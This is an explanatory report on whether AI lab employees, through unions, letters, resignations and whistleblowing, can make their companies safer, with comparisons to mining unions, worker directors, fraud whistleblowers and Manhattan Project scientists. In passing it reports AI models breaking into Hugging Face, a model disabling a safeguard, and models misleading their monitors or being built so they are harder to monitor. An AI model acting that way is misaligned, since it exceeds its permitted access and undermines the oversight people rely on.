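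On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts it at 1,200. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December.

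If the unions win recognition, organisers intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Steinhorn reports that management says staff could bargain only over hours and holiday pay. Management has a fairly strong argument under UK law, because a union recognised through the committee has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. Recognition would still make it easier for employees to find out how many of their colleagues share their objections.

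The campaign may already have had a smaller effect. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who took part in it, resigned in October over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bans staff from criticising the company for life, and Steinhorn reports the company is now looking to amend it.

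These disputes are an imperfect guide to how employees would respond to a dangerous model. Many objectors think it is wrong to help a particular army or government, however reliable the AI is. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States seem to worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. An engineer who would resign over a drone contract might not object to a hasty public release, or vice versa.

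### OpenAI's political positions

OpenAI's staff appear to have changed the company's politics more than its Pentagon contract. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, which some OpenAI researchers had criticised openly. The company also backed an Illinois bill that would require more transparency from AI developers. It endorsed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute, although it had worked to weaken or defeat audit proposals elsewhere, including in Massachusetts.

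Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push OpenAI away from opposing regulation and candidates who supported it, and towards working with state legislators. Nobody has published how many took part, but Curi describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers who publicly dispute company strategy. Some of them have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and could easily move to a rival. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

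OpenAI gave a different explanation for the change. A spokesperson said that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company had paused some of its development afterwards. However, a company that wants to look in control of its policy has a reason to deny that staff pressure changed it, and staff have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

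People close to the companies gave a less flattering explanation. They said voters had become more hostile to AI and some regulation looked inevitable, so companies had started trying to shape the rules in their favour instead of blocking them. Late support for the California bill fits this explanation well, because a company that opposes a bill until it seems likely to pass and then endorses it gives up very little and may gain some goodwill.

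Brockman's donation is better evidence of staff influence than the bills are. Researchers had complained specifically about that political group, and the decision was up to Brockman, who worked with them every day. But he might also have decided that the group was losing, or that the donation had become bad publicity for OpenAI. Private messages between Brockman and his colleagues might show his reasons, but none have become public.

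Some people in Washington believe the researchers' account and dislike what it describes. An anonymous source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer a leader on policy. Others complained that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. The source may have wanted OpenAI to keep fighting regulation, and a White House official called the company an "incredible partner" in the same article. But the source's criticism is somewhat better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own claims are, because the source had no wish to flatter them.

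It is too early to know whether the change will last. Brockman can donate to the group next year, and OpenAI can oppose the next bill. The company's tolerance also had limits. In October, it dismissed three safety researchers over what it said was a breach of trust.

### Resignation and delay at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that he did not want to contribute. He did not give the company a list of demands. Several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while continuing to work there, which Curi called a remarkable show of solidarity.

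The best-known supporter was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about the danger to humanity, and warned that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios. But he believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", whereas Coxon had accused it of acting irresponsibly. They seem to have had similar beliefs about the risk, but only Coxon thought it was a reason to leave.

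Nearly twelve weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in the second of his *We Must Pace the Frontier* essays that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime. Amodei also paused the general release of new advanced models until Anthropic's safeguards against misuse improved.

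Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. That doesn't rule out pressure from employees, since their worries wouldn't count as an incident. An executive who feared losing more people like Coxon, or losing Hubinger, would have had a practical reason to slow down. The November Axios article about employees' doubts can't have caused the delay, though, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned recent training delays in that article.

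Amodei may well have wanted the delay himself. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, before Coxon resigned, and had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. The Hugging Face break-in also gave him reason to worry about security, even though it happened to a rival. If he and his staff both wanted to slow down, calling the delay a concession would be misleading. His employees may still have helped by finding the problems that persuaded him, or by assuring him that they would accept the downsides. No published account shows who first proposed the delay.

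The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5–7% of its length. The effect is probably small partly because Anthropic's rivals kept training while it paused, and partly because its own researchers could continue smaller experiments and have better methods ready by January.

This estimate measures when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safely Anthropic will handle them. Suppose the company spends the six weeks fixing a flaw that would have let thieves copy its next model, cutting the chance of theft from 2% to 1%. The delay would then have been very useful even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. If the company instead spends the six weeks on work that makes no difference, the public gains only two or three days. To tell these cases apart, outsiders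 would need to know what Anthropic did with the time and how well its new safeguards performed.

### Did employees stop a deployment?

There is no good evidence that employees in any of these episodes stopped a lab from deploying a dangerous model. The Maven protest ended one company's contract, but the military kept using the technology. The 2026 letters did not prevent the agreements with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's political changes did not concern any particular model. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November did hold back deployment, but nothing published shows that staff forced him to do it.

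The public record probably misses some of employees' successes. An engineer who finds a serious fault during testing may persuade her manager to delay the release, and neither has any reason to tell a journalist. Open letters and resignations tend to happen after quiet objections have failed. A list of public disputes could therefore make employees look less effective than they are.

Even where employees clearly changed something, the effect on risk depends on what other people did next. Suppose a company's targeting software would wrongly mark 100 civilians a year as fighters, and staff persuade the company to withdraw. If a rival takes over at once with equally accurate software, the number stays at 100. If the rival's software is worse, the number might rise to 120. If finding a replacement takes a year, the protest prevents those 100 errors, but analysts working without the software may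 make their own. Nobody appears to have done this calculation for Maven with real figures.

A policy change is further removed from reducing risk. OpenAI's support for the California audit bill would make people safer only if it helped the bill become law, auditors then found a fault that the company had missed, and the company fixed it. For several years, Google's promise about weapons restricted what the company could build, but other companies had made no such promise.

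| Episode | Who took part | What changed | Other possible causes | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 signers, at least 12 resignations | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons | Bad publicity, academics' letter | Other companies took over; Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Letters on military use, 2026 | About 900–1,100 signers in February, over 600 in April | The companies signed Pentagon agreements anyway | – | – |
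| DeepMind union, 2026 | 98% of union members who voted | Talks, then a request for a ballot | – | No ballot by early December |
| OpenAI's politics, 2026 | A small group of researchers, number unknown | Brockman cancelled $25 million; OpenAI backed two state bills | Safety incidents, public hostility to AI | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | One resignation, several public supporters | Training delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new advanced models paused | Amodei's own views, security worries | Delay due to end in January 2027 |

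## Have workers made other industries safer?

The record of staff pressure at AI companies is short and much of it is private. Workers in older industries have tried for much longer to make their employers safer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

How far each case applies to AI depends on who gets hurt. A miner has a personal reason to report a loose roof, because he may have to work under it. False figures don't physically endanger an accountant, and she could lose her job or the value of her shares by reporting them. Most harms from AI are more like false accounts, because a model that helps criminals or gives bad medical advice mainly hurts people outside the company. Human extinction would be an exception, since it would kill the lab's staff too, but it gives employees a reason to act only if they believe it could happen.

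### Unions in coal mines

Coal miners' unions have campaigned for safety since the nineteenth century. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) tests whether they made mines safer by comparing union and non-union mines in the United States, using data on 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. The injury reports come from the federal mine safety regulator, and the records of which mines had a union come from the Department of Energy.

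The union mines were more than three times as large on average, so a simple comparison of injuries would be misleading. Morantz used a statistical model that adjusts for hours worked, mine size, age, productivity, location, mining method, and recent injuries and penalties. These are the main estimates:

| Type of harm | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer |
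| Traumatic injuries (such as fractures, burns and amputations, and all deaths) | 24% fewer |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries (such as repetitive strain) | 35% more |

The plausible range is 29–83% fewer deaths and 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the one for deaths, because only 353 miners died in these mines over the period.

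Union mines had fewer deaths but reported more injuries. Morantz attributes this to union miners reporting more of their minor injuries. Suppose 50 miners strain their backs at each of two mines. If 40 report it at the union mine and only 25 at the other, where they fear the boss's reaction, the union mine appears to have 60% more back strains. Deaths and most amputations are hard to hide, so those figures are more reliable.

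Union mines might also have been safer for reasons other than the union. Most earlier researchers thought that dangerous mines were more likely to unionise, in which case the study underestimates how much unions help. But owners who spend little on safety may be good at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are.

Morantz also compared the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union. Deaths were still about 62% lower with a union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could easily be chance. Morantz puts little weight on this comparison because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption at around the same time, such as a new operator or a collapse in production. Other researchers also can't easily rerun the analysis, since the Department of Energy does not allow Morantz to share the union records. The study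 is good but not conclusive evidence that unions save miners' lives.

The United Mine Workers, the main miners' union, had safety committees that carried out their own inspections, accompanied federal inspectors and trained miners. Under the union's contract with a large group of coal companies, the committees could also shut down a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases.

These powers seem to have worked best in large mines. Unionization was associated with about 30% fewer traumatic injuries in the largest quarter of mines, but with no clear benefit in the smaller half. A small mine may not have enough people to run an active committee.

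The safety benefit from unions also took a long time to appear. Studies of the 1970s generally found none, and Morantz found only a small and uncertain difference in traumatic injuries from 1993 to 1998. After that, union mines had about a third fewer of these injuries. Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that the union needed years to train enough members to use their rights well. AI lab employees might not have that long if labs automate much of their work within a few years.

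### Workers on company boards

Seats on the board could give workers more power than a safety committee does, because boards can dismiss executives. Large German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and monitors their executives. Workers elect a third of its members in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders' side has the deciding vote in a tie.

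The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because the companies that have them differ from others in size and age. Until 1994, German law required even small stock corporations to give workers a third of the board seats. A new law removed this requirement for corporations created after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones. Researchers could therefore compare small corporations founded shortly before and after that date, which were very similar except that only the older ones had to have worker directors.

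In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Economists call this a natural experiment because the law, rather than the companies or their workers, decided which companies had worker directors. They also compared limited liability companies founded before and after the same date. The reform did not affect these companies, so any difference between them would have come from something other than worker directors.

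*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a summary of research, reports that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimate rules out a rise of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors invested slightly more, if anything, although some economists had predicted that workers would use their seats to take money out of the company and so discourage investment. Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 and saw small gains in wages and somewhat larger ones in productivity. A study of large French companies found similar results, even though French unions and managers are more hostile to each other.

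Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why the effects are small. Worker directors are nearly always in the minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workers already have an informal say in how their workplace runs. Unions and labour laws may also have dealt with the worst problems before they reach the board.

The first reason probably matters most for AI. If a lab's employees elected a third of its board, their directors could ask questions and see documents, but couldn't stop a release that the other directors wanted. The other two reasons suggest that worker directors might make more of a difference in the United States, where unions are weaker.

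These studies measured wages, investment and productivity, so they are only indirect evidence about pollution or dangerous products. Workers whose jobs depend on a harmful product may have no more reason than shareholders to vote against it. Volkswagen's workers held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known about the software, but their presence didn't prevent the fraud.

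Worker directors would also represent what most employees want, which may not be caution. If OpenAI's staff had elected a third of its board in November 2023, those directors would presumably have voted to keep Sam Altman.

### Employees who expose fraud

Fraud is a closer match for AI because the victims are mostly outsiders, such as investors, customers and taxpayers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. (They are "alleged" because companies almost always settle such cases without admitting wrongdoing.) For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

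Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US securities regulator, even though finding fraud is part of the job for both. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, without having to look for it as an outsider would. This supports the argument that AI lab employees will often spot problems before regulators do.

Employees may have exposed more than 17% of the frauds, since some may have secretly tipped off the journalists or investors who got the credit. But in many of the other cases, an employee probably knew about the fraud and said nothing. The study also can't include frauds that nobody exposed.

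Money seems to have made a large difference to whether employees spoke up. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Much of healthcare's revenue comes from the government, and under US law a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for some of them.

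The successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million, about as much as the average Anthropic employee held in equity when the company went public. A reward that would change a hospital clerk's life might do much less to persuade an Anthropic engineer. Research by Ronghuo Zheng, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, suggests that oversized payments can also discourage people from raising problems internally, and so delay a solution.

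Speaking up was risky. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not do it again. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 in response to several large accounting scandals, gave whistleblowers new legal protection. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this led more employees to expose fraud, but their sample ended only about two years after the Act took effect, so the law may have had too little time to work.

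Exposing fraud at a company may make further fraud there less likely. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that companies accused by whistleblowers misreported their finances less for at least two years afterward, compared with similar companies. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. This may be because whistleblowers supply better evidence, or because they are more likely to come forward when the fraud is worse.

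Fraud is an optimistic comparison for AI for two reasons. Fraud is illegal, whereas a lab may be able to release a risky model without breaking any law. Investors can also recover some of their money after a fraud is exposed, but exposing a lab's mistake after a catastrophe would be too late to help the victims.

### Why more complaints can be a good sign

Employees who report a problem internally may get it fixed before it hurts anyone. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 public US companies. Most had little to do with public danger, and about 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination. About 8% concerned workplace safety, and fewer than 1% concerned accounting.

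Stubben and Welch found that companies with more employee reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. If more reports mainly meant more problems, these companies should have had more legal trouble. The finding suggests that the number of reports depends more on how willing employees are to talk about problems.

The differences were modest at first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of companies do. The company with the busier hotline had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and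 paid 20.4% less.

A company that receives more reports can end up with fewer remaining problems. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 60, while another has 80 and its staff report 10. If both companies fix everything reported, the first has 40 problems left and the second has 70.

The hotlines themselves may not be the reason for fewer lawsuits. Well-managed companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better training. Consistent with this, companies with weaker governance and those with more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less in the earlier version.

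Outsiders shouldn't be reassured if an AI lab announces that nobody used its anonymous reporting channel all year. Its staff may have had nothing to report, but they may also have expected managers to ignore or punish them. A lab that received 200 reports and could show what it had done about each would give better evidence of safety. If regulators penalised labs for the number of reports they received, executives would have a reason to discourage reporting.

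### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

Hotlines help only if managers are willing to change their plans. The physicists and chemists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, understood the weapon better than almost anyone. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the scientists tried to influence how the United States would use the bomb against Japan.

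On 11 June, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They also warned that secrecy would not keep America ahead for long and that other nations might need only three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

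The report had almost no chance of changing the decision. On 1 June, a government committee had already recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. James Franck, who led the Chicago group, took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, attached a note criticising the report for overlooking the lives the bomb might save. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, later said it felt as if a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

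Four of the project's most senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They doubted that a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. The dispute was therefore partly between scientists of different rank, but the senior ones may have sincerely disagreed about how to end the war with the fewest deaths.

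In July, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed, including Szilard. Most were junior or mid-level staff, but a few were directors or their deputies.

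Truman never saw the petition. The people it criticised controlled the only official route to him. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it through an army officer to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves held it until August, and then one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret while Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

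Secrecy also limited how many people could sign the petition. Many of the project's workers did not know they were building a bomb. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, the military stopped the petition from circulating because it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Oppenheimer persuaded a colleague not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Restrictions on information at AI labs could likewise keep worried employees from finding one another.

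A secret ballot in Chicago that month gives a better idea of what the scientists wanted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, recorded the choices of 150 people:

| How to use the bomb | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| In whatever way would bring Japan's surrender with the fewest American casualties | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
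| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 11% |
| No use in the war, and as much secrecy as possible | 2% |

In the ballot, 127 people preferred something short of immediate full use, compared with the 70 who signed Szilard's petition. As with *Pacing the Frontier*, the number of signatures was a poor guide to how many people had doubts. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean a harmless explosion or an attack on a military base, so Szilard and Groves might each have claimed those voters.

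The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left the project on Christmas Eve 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up on its own bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking why others who had also joined because of the German bomb stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

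Rotblat's departure put no public pressure on the project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, and although he showed that the charges were false, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice, and colleagues who had the same doubts couldn't learn from his departure that he shared them.

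The objectors may have been wrong that a demonstration would have saved lives, but their expertise did not get them a proper hearing, and objecting hurt some of their careers. Few of the people who signed the petition continued working on weapons after the war. Many couldn't get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work. Officials also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important".

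### Which of these conditions do AI labs meet?

Where workers reduced harm, they generally had some combination of a formal right to act, an outside authority to turn to, protection from punishment and a specific hazard to point to. Union miners had all four. Healthcare workers who exposed fraud often had poor protection, but they could take evidence of a particular crime to the government and might receive a large reward. The Chicago scientists had no right to be heard, no independent authority to turn to and little protection. These cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The evidence for legal protection is the weakest, since fraud reporting did not noticeably increase after the 2002 law.

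AI employees have some formal rights, but these are mostly rights to receive information and to complain. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules give ordinary employees a power comparable to the miners' committees' power to close part of a mine. Union recognition at Google DeepMind would not by itself give staff such a power either.

An AI lab employee could tell regulators in California or the European Union that her company had ignored its own safety procedures. But while a mine inspector can check a roof against detailed rules, these regulators have no similarly settled standard for how often a model may mislead the people monitoring it before it becomes too dangerous to release.

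Some AI employees are better protected than others when they raise safety concerns. California law covers some who report serious dangers, and skilled researchers can usually find another job more easily than most miners or hospital clerks could. But engineers whose visas depend on their employer have much more to lose. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also have made other employees more cautious.

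AI employees can point to a specific hazard for only some of their concerns. An engineer who can show that her company skipped a promised test, or that a model disabled a safeguard, has evidence that a manager or regulator can check. A colleague who thinks the company should not build superintelligence at all is making a forecast, as Franck's group did, and executives can reject it without disputing any test results.

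## What happens to employees who object, and what protects them?

Employees who raise safety concerns at an AI lab risk losing their jobs, their unvested equity and the goodwill of potential employers. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could also lose their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company and barred them from disclosing the ban. Company documents let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement.

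Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. Many others had apparently signed. AIWI cites an estimate from an online forum that the agreements bound more than 500 former employees.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he said he hadn't known about. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Kokotajlo kept his vested equity, and within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel theirs and had released most of them from the ban on criticism.

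The threat may have worked well even though OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees who had signed could not criticise the company or explain their silence, so the public probably heard too little from them before May 2024. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is unusually strong evidence of how much he cared, because he was ready to give up most of what his family owned to remain free to speak. We can infer little from it about his colleagues, some of whom may have signed because they had no criticism to make.

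### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much either, because they protect people who report violations, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

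The letter made four demands of AI companies, and the companies have met them only in part:

| Demand | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticising the company over risks, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI dropped its ban in 2024. Google DeepMind's contracts still contained a lifelong ban in October 2026, which it is looking to amend |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and update the board on it, but not to involve an independent body |
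| A culture of open criticism, in which staff can take concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets | Mixed. Several Anthropic researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon and stayed in their jobs, but OpenAI's 2026 dismissals may have discouraged its staff |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading lab appears to have agreed |

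The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who published a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them. As a compromise, the signers wrote that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

The reporting channel required by California's SB 53 falls well short of what the employees had in mind. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the company runs the channel itself and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying to identify who sent a report.

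### Google's dismissals in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They were protesting Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protest, counted about 50 firings in all.

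Google kept the contract and said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices. The organisers replied that some had been bystanders.

A company might dismiss people for occupying an executive's office whatever they were protesting, so the episode is a poor guide to how Google would treat an engineer who reported a faulty model. But it showed employees that Google would dismiss dozens of people at once. The 50 people dismissed were about 0.03% of Alphabet's workforce, far too few for their departure to harm the company much.

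### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused them of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

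By then Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They describe a different situation for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation as the work went on, and the letter states that he made every effort to follow them. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
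- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, consulted his managers and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

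The three also deny leaking information for a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that they had little reason to, because the story undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

If this account is complete, dismissing Wang was very harsh, and the other two were doing their jobs. But the account gives only one side. It also confirms that Wang opened an email she shouldn't have seen and that Balesni gave edited material to outsiders, so OpenAI's accusation has at least some basis.

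OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks each researcher mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The company may be protecting secrets or the researchers' privacy, or it may have a weak case. It would help to know whether OpenAI also dismissed staff who shared comparable material with business partners. If it did, its explanation would be easier to believe, but if those staff kept their jobs, the researchers' dismissals would look much more like punishment for safety work.

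The letter does not accuse OpenAI of retaliation, but Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, other staff may become more cautious because they don't know exactly what to avoid. A researcher who works with METR might now ask a lawyer before sending each message, or send fewer messages. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the dismissals were justified. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives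 had asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, and had earlier annoyed executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

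Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either. Her case also shows that people who object are not always junior.

### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

A few disputed dismissals can't show how often people suffer for speaking up. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for a pattern in other industries. They drew 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. Beri usually spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

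At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for another three, which gives a range of 57–67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half the group and helped between 17% and 30%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have moral motives. Many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had a financial reason. Whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to correct for this, but nobody can check a motive directly. If the finding is roughly right, some AI employees would probably speak up even at the cost of their equity, as Kokotajlo did.

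Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their own organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. AIWI's study of six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies found that all six had tried internal channels first. Reporting internally first takes time. In Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing typically went on for about three years, whereas a lab may release a model within weeks of testing it.

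Beri and Baker warn that their sample favours famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, so the rate of retaliation among everyone who reports a problem may be lower than 57%. But the sample would also miss people whose employers silenced them completely, so the true rate could be higher. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. At least a third of the 30 whistleblowers were executives, perhaps because executives have access to more information, so junior people are not the only ones who take this risk.

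### Do lab employees trust their reporting channels?

Nobody has published reliable figures on how much lab employees trust the reporting channels they have, and AIWI's survey of lab staff has apparently still produced no results. The best evidence is AIWI's earlier research with current and former lab insiders, summarised in its *AI Companies*. Many interviewees did not know about their employer's reporting system or did not understand it.

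Some insiders suspected that reporting a concern would be useless, or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically find out if someone took whistleblowing training.

AIWI doesn't say how many people these findings are based on, and it campaigns for better reporting systems. People who distrust their employer's system were also probably more willing to talk. Still, the fear of subtle consequences seems reasonable, since a manager can give someone duller work or a smaller equity grant without explaining why.

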